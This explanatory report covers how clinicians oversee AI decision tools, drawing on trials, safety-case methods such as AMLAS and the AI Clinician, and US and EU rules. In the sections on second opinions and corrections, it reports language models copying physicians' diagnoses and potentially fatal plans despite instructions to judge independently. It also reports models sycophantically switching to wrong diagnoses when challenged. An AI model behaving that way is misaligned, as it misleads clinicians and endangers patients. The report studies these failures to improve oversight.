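The AI's own answers averaged 87%, so a physician could have scored well by copying them. The researchers reminded participants that the AI could be wrong but planted no errors for them to find. The trial is therefore weak evidence about which order helps physicians catch errors.

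Asking physicians for their own answer first reveals when the AI's advice makes a decision worse. After the physicians saw the AI's answer, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. This comparison isn't possible for physicians who saw the AI's answer first, because they had recorded no earlier answer. Some of them may have abandoned a good idea before writing it down.

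### When a second opinion echoes the first

The physicians who answered first were supposed to get an independent second opinion, so the system was instructed to analyse the case on its own before considering what the physician had written. During the sessions, the researchers saw signs that it wasn't doing this, and they checked a sample afterwards.

Everett and colleagues took 29 cases from each group, matched so that both sets came from the same two patients, and counted how often the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of a physician's initial diagnoses. This happened in 3% of cases (one of 29) when the AI did not have access to the physician's answer, which shows how often the two would overlap without copying. It happened in 48% (14 of 29) when the AI had access to the answer. For recommended next steps, complete overlap rose from 24% to 52%.

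The sample was small and the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, but the difference in diagnoses is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance. Because a language model's output depends on all the text it receives, withholding the physician's opinion is much more reliable than telling the model to ignore it. The AI listed five diagnoses, so it had room for two others even when it repeated all three of the physician's.

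Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) studied the effect on a larger scale in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 case records from the New England Journal of Medicine and 21 variants of eight language models, all since superseded. The variants differed partly in how much reasoning the model did before answering. Each variant diagnosed each case 20 times on its own and 20 times after reading a misleading list of diagnoses that left out the correct one.

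The misleading list lowered the models' chance of including the correct diagnosis by 5.4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 14 of the 21 variants. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while one variant of Gemini 3 Pro gained 0.2. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without extra reasoning and between 1.7 and 4.4 points with it. Extra reasoning did not consistently help Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro.

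An expert's list raised the figure by 20.4 points on average. The list contained the correct diagnosis, so a model could have gained by copying it rather than through good teamwork.

Some models also copied dangerous plans. The misleading material included next steps that an inexperienced doctor might suggest, and clinicians had rated how much harm each could do. Of the steps they considered potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 78% at least once in its 20 runs. One variant of Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11%.

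A physician who doesn't know that the model sometimes copies their diagnosis will be too reassured when it agrees. Suppose a physician's leading diagnosis is right 70% of the time. An independent model names the same diagnosis in 80% of the cases where the physician is right and in 10% of those where the physician is wrong. When the two agree, the diagnosis is right about 95% of the time. Now suppose the model copies the physician in half of all cases and answers independently in the rest. The two agree more often, but the diagnosis is right in only about 79% of the cases where they agree. Copying does the most harm when the physician is wrong, because that is when they are most likely to need a second opinion.

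Lopez and colleagues recommend that clinicians using easily swayed models get the model's answer before typing in their own thoughts. But a clinician who reads that answer straight away may anchor on it. Software could avoid both problems by running the model on the case in the background and hiding the answer until the clinician has recorded a judgement. This would take the clinician no longer than deciding first already does.

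Hiding the clinician's opinion from the model is harder in a real hospital, because much of it is already in the record. Earlier notes name a suspected disease, and the choice of tests reveals what the doctor suspected. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had to remove the clinicians' assessments, plans and diagnoses when they replayed real admissions to AI systems in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*. A tool that reads the whole, unedited record may repeat the ward team's mistake even if nobody tells it what the team thinks.

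When clinicians do share their thoughts, admitting doubt helps. Lopez and colleagues added a statement that the clinician was not confident in their reasoning. With three models, this recovered the correct diagnoses lost to misleading input and kept the benefit of expert input. But it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous next steps. The method also depends on clinicians knowing when to doubt themselves.

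### Cognitive forcing

A design uses cognitive forcing if it makes people think before they accept an answer. The idea comes from emergency medicine. *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003) proposed that doctors learn to monitor their own thinking and use set strategies against known pitfalls. A doctor might always ask what else could explain a patient's chest pain before settling on a diagnosis. Doctors had to remember to use these strategies, but software can build the pause into the screen.

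Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs on 199 members of the public. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In one design, participants saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked for it. In another they gave their own answer first, and in the third they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion. Other participants saw the suggestion at once with an explanation, or worked without the AI.

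| Participants | Chose the right ingredient, all questions | Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

Forced reflection helped people resist wrong suggestions, but they still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. Overall, they were no more accurate than people who saw the suggestion immediately, so forced reflection must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right. Based on the published averages, it lowered accuracy by about five percentage points in those cases and raised it by 19 when the AI was wrong. This is more than a general shift towards rejecting suggestions, which is what the veterinary radiologists' results looked like.

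The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so making people wait half a minute may work about as well as making them commit to an answer, at least for choosing ingredients. Clinicians would probably find the wait more annoying because they can't do anything during it.

Forced reflection doesn't always work in clinical tasks. Requiring people to enter an answer can't make them think hard about it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 participants made psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. Three designs meant to force reflection failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy demanding thinking.

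The most discouraging result comes from the trial with the deteriorating AI, which npj Digital Medicine published in November 2026. In it, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI that the researchers made less and less reliable. According to Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, the AI was right 90% of the time in the first block of cases, then 60%, then 50%, and finally never. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Those who formed a view before seeing the AI's answer did no better overall than those who saw it first, and they did worse in the last block (52% compared with 65%).

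There were only about 24 physicians in each group, and Neely gives no margin of error, so the 13-point gap may be partly due to chance. More than a third of the participants were still in training. In the last block, the researchers deliberately mismatched the sounds with the visual cues, so physicians who judged first had to rely on contradictory evidence and might have committed to a poor answer before the AI gave another poor one. Few real tools fail as completely or abruptly as this AI did.

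The trial undermines the claim that judging first will alert clinicians to a failing tool. The physicians who judged first could compare their own answer with the tool's on every case, but even when asked, only a third of them said they had noticed the tool's decline. The trial doesn't show that judging first generally harms clinicians.

These results are easier to reconcile if a first judgement is only as useful as the clinician's unaided skill. In the meal experiment, people working alone were right on about half of the questions the AI got wrong, so thinking first could help them catch its errors. The Imperial physicians also knew roughly what dose a patient with sepsis should get. But someone who can't interpret a confusing heart sound gains little from guessing first. A hospital would therefore have good reason to ask for a first judgement on tasks its clinicians do well alone, and less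 reason on tasks where they depend on the tool.

A hospital can also collect clinicians' first judgements and track how often they differ from a tool's advice. If the two normally disagree on 10% of cases and the figure rises to 25%, something has changed, even if no individual has noticed. Neely reports that the heart-sound trial's researchers favour this kind of monitoring. Changes are harder to detect when clinicians see the advice first, because their answers drift towards it.

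### Two independent answers and a tie-breaker

Berger and colleagues propose that the clinician and the AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If the two agree, that answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. The researchers tested this method by recombining the answers that people in their ten datasets had given without AI help. The method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice.

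However, when the AI was wrong, the method was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice. If the first person makes the same error as the AI, the answer is accepted without further review. Even when the first person disagreed with a wrong AI, the tie-breaker sided against the AI only 47% of the time, probably because cases that mislead a model often mislead people too. People who received the AI's advice rejected it 80% of the time in such cases.

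The method performed better because the AI was right in 77% of cases, and tie-breakers accepted its correct answers much more readily than people who received them as advice. On these figures, the advantage would disappear if mistakes that began with the AI mattered about three times as much as other mistakes. A hospital might weigh them that way if the AI's errors were more bizarre or more dangerous than its doctors'.

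The method also needs a second person for 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. This could save time in a busy screening programme where two radiologists already read every mammogram, but a general practice with one doctor could not staff it.

### Confidence, abstention and deferral

A tool can select cases by estimating how likely it is to be right, instead of relying on disagreement. It can display that estimate, abstain (give no answer) when the estimate is low, or defer by passing the case to a clinician. Abstention and deferral should help clinicians notice a problem, because a missing answer is hard to overlook and leaves them no wrong suggestion to anchor on.

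Models that defer to clinicians predate today's language models. Everett and colleagues describe 2020 work in which Wilder and others trained a model to find breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. The training accounted for pathologists' strengths and weaknesses, so that the model was most effective where they were weakest and learned when to hand a case over to them.

The estimate is useful only if it means what it appears to mean. A tool is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right:

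share of outputs that are right, among those with stated confidence p = p

If a tool is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. The table shows 1,000 outputs from an invented tool with perfect calibration.

| Stated confidence | Outputs | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 800 | 16 |
| 80% | 150 | 30 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 |

If this tool defers whenever its confidence is below 90%, clinicians receive 200 cases, a fifth of the total, and have a chance to catch 55 of the 71 errors. The tool gives the other 16 wrong answers a confidence of 98%, so it doesn't defer them. Even a perfectly calibrated tool gets one in 50 answers wrong when its confidence is 98%.

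The trigger works less well when the tool is overconfident. Suppose that only 94% of the answers with a stated confidence of 98% are right. Then 48 of the 800 outputs that nobody reviews are wrong, and the trigger catches only about half of all the errors, although the screen looks no different. Because the trigger depends on the tool's own estimate, it fails whenever the cause of an error also raises the tool's stated confidence. Clinicians may make the problem worse if they treat the absence of a warning as reassurance, as the students in the prescribing experiment did with missing alerts.

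Calibration alone doesn't make a tool informative either. The invented tool is right 92.9% of the time overall, so if it attached a confidence of 92.9% to every output, it would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help clinicians decide which outputs to check.

Deferral also improves the result only if the clinician does better than the tool on the deferred cases. For outputs with 80% confidence, a clinician who ignores the tool's answer has to be right more than 80% of the time. This may be difficult, since many of those cases will be hard for people too.

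Research gives little reason to expect that displaying an AI's confidence helps people. In the meal experiment, participants who saw a message giving the AI's confidence whenever it was low did not do significantly better than those who saw only an explanation. The 8% in the table covers both groups.

The veterinary radiologists saw a percentage for every finding, along with a red triangle if it was 60% or higher. The researchers had told them that the percentages might not be true probabilities. Among radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start, 20% reported findings that the AI rated at 55% to 59%, and 48% reported those rated at 60% to 65%. A few points of confidence can't justify such a jump, so the triangle probably caused most of it. Among radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's results, the figures were 25% and 40%. A warning symbol can evidently lead people to treat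 a borderline estimate as a finding.

### Unstable answers and rare presentations

Hospitals can also look for signs of error that don't depend on the model's stated confidence. Language models often give different answers to the same question, as the one in Everett's trial did, and an answer that changes from run to run is suspect. A hospital could run a model several times on each case and ask a clinician to review any answer that varies.

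Lopez and colleagues tested a related filter on the dangerous next steps that models had copied from misleading clinicians. The filter kept only recommendations that appeared in more than half of 20 runs. The average share of potentially fatal steps that got through fell from 32% to 5%, and it fell to zero for ten of the 21 variants. The filter also removed about a fifth of the helpful steps that experts had suggested.

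But GPT-4o still repeated 30% of the potentially fatal steps, and Llama 3.3 repeated 33%, because they did so in most of their runs. Repeating the runs removes occasional errors, but when a model copies the doctor's mistake every time, the mistake remains and may even look more trustworthy because it is consistent. The models that were most easily misled therefore benefited least from the safeguard.

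A rule that sends patients with unusual symptoms to a senior doctor has a similar gap. Early Addison's disease may look like ordinary tiredness, so it would not trigger the rule.

Random checks avoid this weakness, since they don't depend on the case looking difficult or the model being unsure. They catch few individual errors unless the sample is large, but a hospital can use them to estimate how many errors its triggers miss. If clinicians reviewed 5%, or 40, of the 800 confident outputs in the example, they would probably find at most two or three errors. Over a year, such reviews might provide enough data to show that outputs with a stated confidence of 98% were correct only 94% of the time.

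### After the clinician catches an error

Noticing an error doesn't always keep it out of a patient's care. Chen and colleagues cite a deployment in African primary care in which 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations reached the final clinical documentation. A tool that advises throughout a hospital stay may also carry an early mistake into later recommendations, so the clinician has to correct the tool as well as the decision.

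Chen and colleagues tested how well AI systems recover from such a mistake. They replayed hospital admissions and teaching cases one step at a time, giving each system only the information available by then. When a system made its first serious error, they ran the next two steps several times from the same point. In one version, they told the system only that its decision was not accepted and that it should reconsider. In another, they gave it a structured correction stating the problem, the right action and the reason. Physicians and other raters with clinical backgrounds judged the results for 150 errors without knowing which feedback the system had received.

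The structured correction resolved 73.6% of the errors by the next step, compared with 24.8% for the bare rejection. The same correction written as ordinary prose worked about equally well, so the content seems to matter more than the format. Many accept-or-reject screens offer only the equivalent of the bare rejection, because a clinician can block a recommendation but can't explain what was wrong with it.

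Systems that received the structured correction were also more likely to make a new, unrelated recommendation that could cause harm. This happened within two steps after 30.2% of the corrections and 19.7% of the bare rejections, a difference of 10.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 19.1). Only 39.6% of the errors ended with a sound correction and no new problem.

The count of new problems doesn't show that bare rejection is safer, because it leaves out the original error, which usually remained after a bare rejection. At the next step, the system's decision was acceptable and free of serious potential harm 56% of the time after a structured correction, compared with 15% after a bare rejection. A system that changes its plan also has more opportunities to make new errors than one that keeps its plan.

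The corrections themselves were rarely at fault. Claims that the latest evidence didn't support made up 21% of the new problems after a correction and 13% after a bare rejection. Chen and colleagues suggest that systems kept following a correction after the patient's situation had changed.

The researchers scripted the corrections, so a hurried doctor might write less helpful ones. Most of the systems were fairly small open models, which may recover less well than the best current ones. In a pilot, ten of the raters judged whether the same 50 errors could cause moderate or severe harm, and their agreement was only 0.16 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The figures on new harm are therefore probably less reliable than those on resolved errors.

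A clinician can also correct a model by disputing its output. In Everett's trial, the AI claimed that a patient had a fever, and one physician pointed out that the temperature was only 99.6 °F. The AI immediately agreed, correctly, but some models would have agreed just as readily with a mistaken objection.

Lopez and colleagues measured how often models changed their diagnosis when a clinician argued for a different one. GPT-4o switched from a wrong diagnosis to the right one every time, but it also switched from the right diagnosis to a plausible wrong one 97% of the time. Its agreement was therefore almost no evidence that the clinician was right. Versions of GPT-5 that reasoned before answering switched to a wrong diagnosis only 6% to 7% of the time, but they also accepted a clinician's correction of a real error only 26% to 28% of the time.

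If a model agrees with whatever users tell it, the clinician needs to settle any disagreement using evidence from outside the conversation, such as a test result or a colleague's view. Overruling the model and recording the reason is probably quicker when it keeps repeating its answer despite being corrected. In either case, the correction should state the evidence behind it, so that both the tool and the next doctor can check whether it still applies. For example, an instruction to stop a patient's potassium tablets because of a reading of 6.1 should lapse if the repeat test is normal.

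## The clinician as a safeguard in a safety case

A manufacturer that relies on clinicians to catch a tool's mistakes should be able to explain why it expects them to succeed. Safety assurance is the engineering practice of setting out such reasons and testing them. Engineers first identify hazards, which are states of the system or its use that could lead to patient harm. For each hazard, they set safety requirements that would make it less likely or less harmful. They then gather evidence that the system meets those requirements and use it in a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable for a stated use.

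### From hazards to a safety case

Suppose a tool calculates children's drug doses by weight. One hazard is that a nurse enters the weight in pounds, and the tool reads it as kilograms and recommends more than twice the right dose. A safety requirement might be that the tool flags any weight that is implausible for the child's age. The evidence could be a test with several hundred wrong weights, which would probably show that some errors get through. An entry of 26 kilograms stands out for a two-year-old, but 110 kilograms is conceivable for a 15-year-old who actually weighs 110 pounds. The developer then has to state in the safety case what else protects that teenager, and may be tempted to rely on the pharmacist noticing the error.

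Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, quote the Health Foundation, a British charity, as saying that putting such arguments in writing exposes unstated assumptions so that other people can question them. The pharmacist's vigilance is one such assumption.

Researchers at the University of York adapted the practice to software that learns from data and published their method, Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), in 2021. Its six stages cover the scope of the assurance, the safety requirements, the data, and the model's training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and part of the overall argument, and developers return to an earlier stage when the evidence falls short. The aim is a traceable link from each hazard on the ward to something engineers can test in the model.

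In England, the National Health Service has two clinical risk standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that use their products. The 2018 editions, versions 4.2 and 3.2 respectively, both require a log of hazards, a safety case report and a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician. They cover health software in general, whereas AMLAS deals specifically with machine learning. Having two standards matters for human oversight because a manufacturer may list "the clinician reviews the output" as a protection, but only the hospital can find out whether its staff have time for that review.

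### The AI Clinician and its four hazards

The AI Clinician is an experimental system from Imperial College London that advises on sepsis treatment. Every four hours, it uses 48 facts from the patient's record to recommend a dose range for intravenous fluid and another for vasopressors. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning on the records of past patients, with a reward when a patient was alive after 90 days and a penalty when the patient had died.

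Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied parts of AMLAS to this system. They had no agreed standard of good dosing to test it against and no simulator realistic enough to explore the limits safely, so expert clinicians helped define four scenarios in which a decision would be obviously dangerous. Each involves too much or too little of one or both treatments.

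The table gives the four scenarios and how often they arose among 984,269 decision points in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care records. Blood pressure here is the average over a heartbeat, in millimetres of mercury. Central venous pressure, measured near the heart, is a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation.

| Patient's state | Dangerous decision | Times the state arose | How often clinicians made that decision |
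|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 54% |
| Blood pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and low central venous pressure | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
| Normal blood pressure, high central venous pressure and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 37% |

The original AI Clinician made fewer of these decisions than the doctors in three of the scenarios. The difference in the third row was not statistically significant. Doctors don't agree on exactly where low or high blood pressure begins, so the researchers repeated the comparison with a range of cut-offs.

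The researchers then turned the four scenarios into safety requirements and retrained the model. They kept the reward for survival and added a 30-point penalty, set by trial and error, for every decision that matched one of the scenarios. Across the whole dataset, clinicians made 21,489 unsafe decisions, the original model recommended 20,079 and the retrained model recommended 18,929.

Festor and colleagues emphasise that the retrained model recommended 12% fewer unsafe decisions than clinicians made, but retraining accounts for only about half of that difference. It removed 1,150 of the original model's 20,079 unsafe recommendations, or about 6%.

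The doctors' record may also look worse than it was. They tended to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise relatively well, which may have been deliberate. Some patients were probably at the end of life, although the researchers had tried to exclude such patients. After certain brain haemorrhages, doctors may raise blood pressure on purpose. A rule based on a few measurements counts all of these decisions as unsafe.

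The study also did not show that patients would do better with the retrained model. The retrained model's estimated value was 90, compared with 99.5 for the original model and about zero for the clinicians. The drop was expected because the new scoring included the penalties. The researchers had to estimate all three values from records of patients whose doctors weren't following either model, and they did not assess whether the decisions they called unsafe led to worse outcomes. They describe the work as necessary but not sufficient, and the AI Clinician as a proof of concept that was never meant to be used as it stood.

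### What the assurance left for clinicians to catch

When a patient was in one of the four states, the retrained model still recommended the dangerous decision roughly one time in eight. These 18,929 unsafe recommendations made up only 1.9% of the total because patients were in those states at only about 15% or 16% of decision points.

Clinicians may be a poor check on some of these recommendations. When blood pressure was below 55, the doctors in the database gave no vasopressor and little or no fluid more than half the time. A doctor inclined to do the same will see nothing wrong with a model that recommends it, even if the decision is a mistake.

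A simple program could catch all four scenarios, because they consist of numbers that the system already has. It would compare every recommendation with the scenarios and hold back any that match. Festor and colleagues mention this kind of constraint, which blocks or corrects an action, but chose to change what the model learned instead. A filter would need an exception for the patient with a brain haemorrhage, perhaps by asking the doctor to confirm. Even so, it makes little sense to rely on a clinician to notice something that a program can detect every time.

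Clinicians are more useful against hazards that nobody has written down as rules. The study lists several that a finished system would have to consider, such as giving rapid fluids to a patient with heart failure or fluid in the lungs. Another example is the Nevada woman with the dialysis catheter, whose blood pressure was dangerously low. The scenario about excess fluid applies only to patients with normal blood pressure, so it would not have covered her. The model can also recommend an abrupt change in a vasopressor dose because it uses only the patient's current state.

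The assurance study did not measure whether clinicians would notice any of this. The University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician* describes a simulation with doctors as a later part of the same project. In the Imperial simulation, physicians stopped 83% of unsafe doses, but the researchers had invented those doses and made them extreme. A safety case for the AI Clinician would need a detection rate for the unsafe recommendations the retrained model actually makes, including recommendations to do almost nothing.

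### Weaker control and weaker understanding

Habli and colleagues used the AI Clinician to make a general argument about moral responsibility. Many philosophers hold that people are morally responsible for an action only if they controlled it and understood it well enough. A doctor who decides whether to follow the AI Clinician meets both conditions for that final choice. But the doctor has handed over the earlier work of interpreting the data, and controls and understands that work much less.

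No device records the fluid that patients lose through sweat and breath. The system may recommend more fluid for a patient who is visibly swollen with excess fluid. It may also base its advice on an implausible blood result that a doctor would attribute to a spoiled sample. The doctor can refuse the advice in both cases, but can't correct the reasoning behind it and may not be able to tell that the spoiled sample led to the advice.

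Safety engineers have a similar problem because they can only test a system against a specification. The specification for sepsis treatment consists of vital signs and laboratory results, and leaves out much of what happens on a ward, partly because nobody fully understands what happens there. Doctors treat sepsis in different ways, nurses adjust treatment from minute to minute, and ideas about best practice change. Engineers therefore struggle to estimate or reduce the risk to patients, which weakens both their understanding and their control.

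Habli and colleagues argue that calling the system advisory doesn't solve this, because clinicians must then either take the time to reach their own conclusions, in which case the system adds little, or accept its advice blindly. The advisory role also means that engineers can't assure the software by itself, since the system that has to be safe now includes the clinician.

The second point seems right, but the dilemma is overstated. An independent opinion adds a lot when the clinician is wrong and the tool is right, as the dermatology experiment with CORA showed. Some outputs are also quick to check, so the dilemma is most serious for outputs that take as long to check as to produce, such as a summary that has to be complete.

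Habli and colleagues conclude that a safety case written once, before a tool is in use, is not enough. The tool changes how people work, which can undermine the assumptions behind the safety case. Suppose a hospital measures how often clinicians catch errors in the first month, when they are wary of a new tool. A year later they may trust it more and check less, but the safety case will still contain the old figure. Habli and colleagues want developers to keep updating the safety case with data from real use, including how much clinicians have come to rely on the tool.

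### "The clinician will catch it" as an argument

A safety case that names the clinician as a safeguard makes several claims. The table lists each claim, the evidence that would support it, and a case or experiment in which it failed or was put in doubt.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Where it failed or came under strain |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician has time to check | The length of a proper check, timed during ordinary shifts | Checking a summary of a three-week hospital stay for omissions may take an hour |
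| The clinician is competent to judge | Unaided accuracy on the cases the tool gets wrong | Physicians' own answers were right for only about half of CORA's errors |
| The clinician has independent evidence | Access to the patient, the original scan or the source record | Annie's false diabetes diagnosis entered the record that later readers would consult |
| The clinician has the authority to overrule | Records of staff refusing advice, and of what happened next | A charge nurse repeated the instruction to give fluids after Adam Hart objected |
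| Someone has measured detection in realistic use | Detection and false rejection rates at the tool's real error rate, without prompting | The Imperial researchers asked physicians about every dose, and a third of the doses were unsafe |

To catch an error, a clinician usually needs time, skill, information and authority. A doctor with plenty of time and skill can't check a summary if the original letter is missing. If each condition holds independently for 95% of outputs, all four hold for about 81%. If clinicians catch 83% of errors when all four hold and none otherwise, they catch about 68% overall. An experiment that gives every participant enough time, all the information and full authority measures the 83% rate.

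The fifth claim can't replace the other four either. A measured rate shows how often clinicians caught errors in one setting, and the conditions help predict whether that rate will apply in another. If a hospital halves the length of appointments, it can expect the old detection rate to be out of date even before anyone measures a new one.

Some safety cases use the clinician only as the last safeguard, after input checks, filters and alarms. A lower detection rate can be acceptable in these cases because fewer errors reach the clinician. But the errors that get past these earlier safeguards may be the hardest to see, so engineers shouldn't assume clinicians will catch the usual share of them.

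### Estimating the errors that remain

The basic estimate of what gets past the clinician is simple:

share of outputs that are wrong and uncaught = error rate × (1 − detection rate)

If a hypothetical tool is wrong 5% of the time and clinicians catch 83% of its errors, then 1,000 outputs will contain an average of 50 errors, of which clinicians will miss 8.5. Missed errors therefore affect 0.05 × 0.17 = 0.85% of outputs.

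This assumes that the tool's errors are as easy to catch as those in the experiment that produced the 83%. Suppose instead that 30 of the 50 errors occur in hard cases, where clinicians catch 40%, and 20 in easy cases, where they catch 90%. They miss 18 of the hard errors and two of the easy ones:

(30 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.1) ÷ 1,000 = 2.0%

More than twice as many errors now get through, although neither the tool's error rate nor the clinicians' skill has changed. The same clinicians would detect 83% of errors in an experiment where only 14% were hard. A manufacturer could therefore report its detection rate accurately and still badly underestimate the remaining risk. This effect is larger than the statistical uncertainty in the Imperial figure, whose confidence interval of 75% to 91% would put the first estimate between 0.45% and 1.25%.

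Dividing the errors by difficulty also suggests where to focus effort. The next table starts from the 20 missed errors and shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

| Change | Errors missed per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Clinicians catch every easy error | 18 |
| Clinicians catch 60% of hard errors instead of 40% | 14 |
| The tool makes half as many hard errors | 11 |

Training staff to catch obvious mistakes hardly helps, because they already catch most of them. Improving the tool on hard cases helps most in this example, although it may also be the most difficult change.

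These figures count all errors equally, regardless of the harm they do. A safety case has to weight each kind of error by its consequences, since 20 misspelt place names would matter less than one tenfold overdose. It should also count how often clinicians reject sound advice.

### Vigilance, design and organised oversight

Researchers disagree about how much a safety case should rely on clinicians to catch AI errors. In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argue that human vigilance is unreliable and that medicine relies on it too heavily to make AI safe. They suggest design strategies to make clinicians' vigilance more effective. The experiments largely support their argument, since people who knew that advice could be wrong still followed much of it. But the evidence for particular designs is mixed, including for showing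 explanations and for having clinicians make their own judgement before they see the AI's advice. The safest design changes are probably those that stop errors before they reach a clinician.

A second view is that oversight fails mainly because nobody has specified it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as a deliberate activity, so someone has to assign it to particular people, train them and give them the power to act. On this definition, a doctor who is merely present when an AI produces an answer is not yet an overseer. They judge oversight effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe.

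Their framework separates the task from its oversight, and divides oversight into three layers. Real-time oversight corrects single outputs, systemic oversight looks for patterns across many, and compliance oversight enforces rules and contracts. In one example, a tool marks regions of suspected bleeding in head CT scans and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist who spots a wrong result overrides it and corrects the report. A senior radiologist audits decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for a decline in the tool's performance. If a pattern of errors emerges, a governance committee can limit the tool to certain groups of patients. The clinical lead can suspend it for the affected uses and report the problem to the vendor.

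In this arrangement, finding and reporting a haemorrhage that both the tool and the first radiologist missed can still protect later patients. The amiodarone alert in Boston failed because it lacked such a layer. Doctors could not see from the screen that the alert had stopped working, and staff found the first fault of this kind by chance.

Gaube and colleagues also list conditions for each layer. Overseers must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They then need the authority and skill to intervene, and an intervention that is practical in the time available. These conditions largely match the claims in the safety case, but they also separate noticing a clue from understanding it. A safety case could benefit from the same distinction, because better screen design might help clinicians notice a clue without helping them interpret it correctly.

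The researchers turned the framework into a template and filled it in for four uses of AI, including medical diagnosis and automated insulin delivery. In a hiring example, they found that two people shared responsibility for oversight, so each might leave it to the other. A hospital with a prescriber and a pharmacist could easily have the same problem. The template can show that an oversight arrangement is incoherent, but clinicians may still catch few errors under a coherent one. A hospital has to measure how many they catch, for instance by planting known errors in a test version of the tool.

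The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) takes a similar position in its *Proposed Policy Positions*, which divide "human in the loop" into four loops: clinicians and patients help design the tool, clinicians decide whether to accept its output, an institution decides which tools to deploy, and someone monitors and updates them afterwards. AMIA says that "clinician checks output" is not enough, partly because a clinician has so little information during a single encounter. It also objects to expecting doctors, who train for years in medicine rather than computing, to understand how an algorithm reached its answer.

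AMIA's minimum conditions include openness about training data, a clear statement of the tool's limitations and risks, clinical validation, and monitoring after deployment. AMIA also proposes labels that list a tool's indications and contraindications, as drug labels do. Clinicians can act on a contraindication. The Nevada staff would have learned more from "Do not use in patients on dialysis" than from a description of how the sepsis model works.

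AMIA's proposal says that the degree of human supervision determines how risky a tool is, and that people generally see tools with a clinician in the loop as lower risk. This is reasonable if clinicians catch most of the errors. But if nobody has measured how many they catch, regulators may relax their scrutiny of a tool even though clinicians catch few of its errors.

### What US and EU rules require

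US law gives some tools this kind of relief. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision support from the definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from ordinary medical information, and it must support a health professional's decision without directing it. Finally, it must enable the professional to "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it. A tool that fails any of these criteria remains a device, and its maker generally has to follow the rules for devices.

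The FDA last updated *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its guidance on these criteria, on 29 January 2026. For the fourth criterion, it recommends that developers state whom the tool is for, what data it needs and, in plain language, how they built and tested it. The tool should also show relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unexpected data. The agency advises developers to put the most important information first so that users aren't overloaded.

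Tools for urgent decisions fail the fourth criterion because a clinician is unlikely to have time for an independent review. For example, software that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble may not be regulated as a device, but software that predicts it for the next 24 hours is. In FDA's March 2026 public briefing, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, an official linked this to automation bias, which she said increases when people have to act urgently. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency has not said which decisions count as time-critical. A system like the AI Clinician, which recommends specific doses for patients in intensive care, would almost certainly be a device.

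The fourth criterion requires only that clinicians be able to review the basis of a recommendation, not that they do so or that they catch errors when they do. The FDA says that developers may sometimes need usability testing, but it sets no required rate of error detection. The software in the prescribing experiment linked its alerts to a drug reference, so it would probably have met the criterion, but many students still followed a false alert after reading the page that contradicted it. Information about how a model was built may help a doctor judge which patients to be wary about, but it seldom shows that a particular recommendation is wrong.

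The 2026 guidance also relaxes the FDA's usual expectation that exempt software offer options. The agency no longer intends to enforce device requirements when a tool gives a single recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria. This change may do little harm by itself, since readers in the radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues followed a wrong first suggestion more often when it came in a list of five. But when a tool makes a mistake, its single recommendation is not the appropriate one, and the clinician has to find that out.

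The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system, and requires that the system enable overseers to remain aware of this tendency in themselves. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

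Article 14 is closer to the list of claims in a safety case, since it covers authority and competence as well as information. Its weakness is its emphasis on awareness of automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions prevented this bias, so a manufacturer that only displays a warning about it would probably change little. The article requires oversight to be effective, which could support a demand for measured detection rates, but it doesn't specify any.

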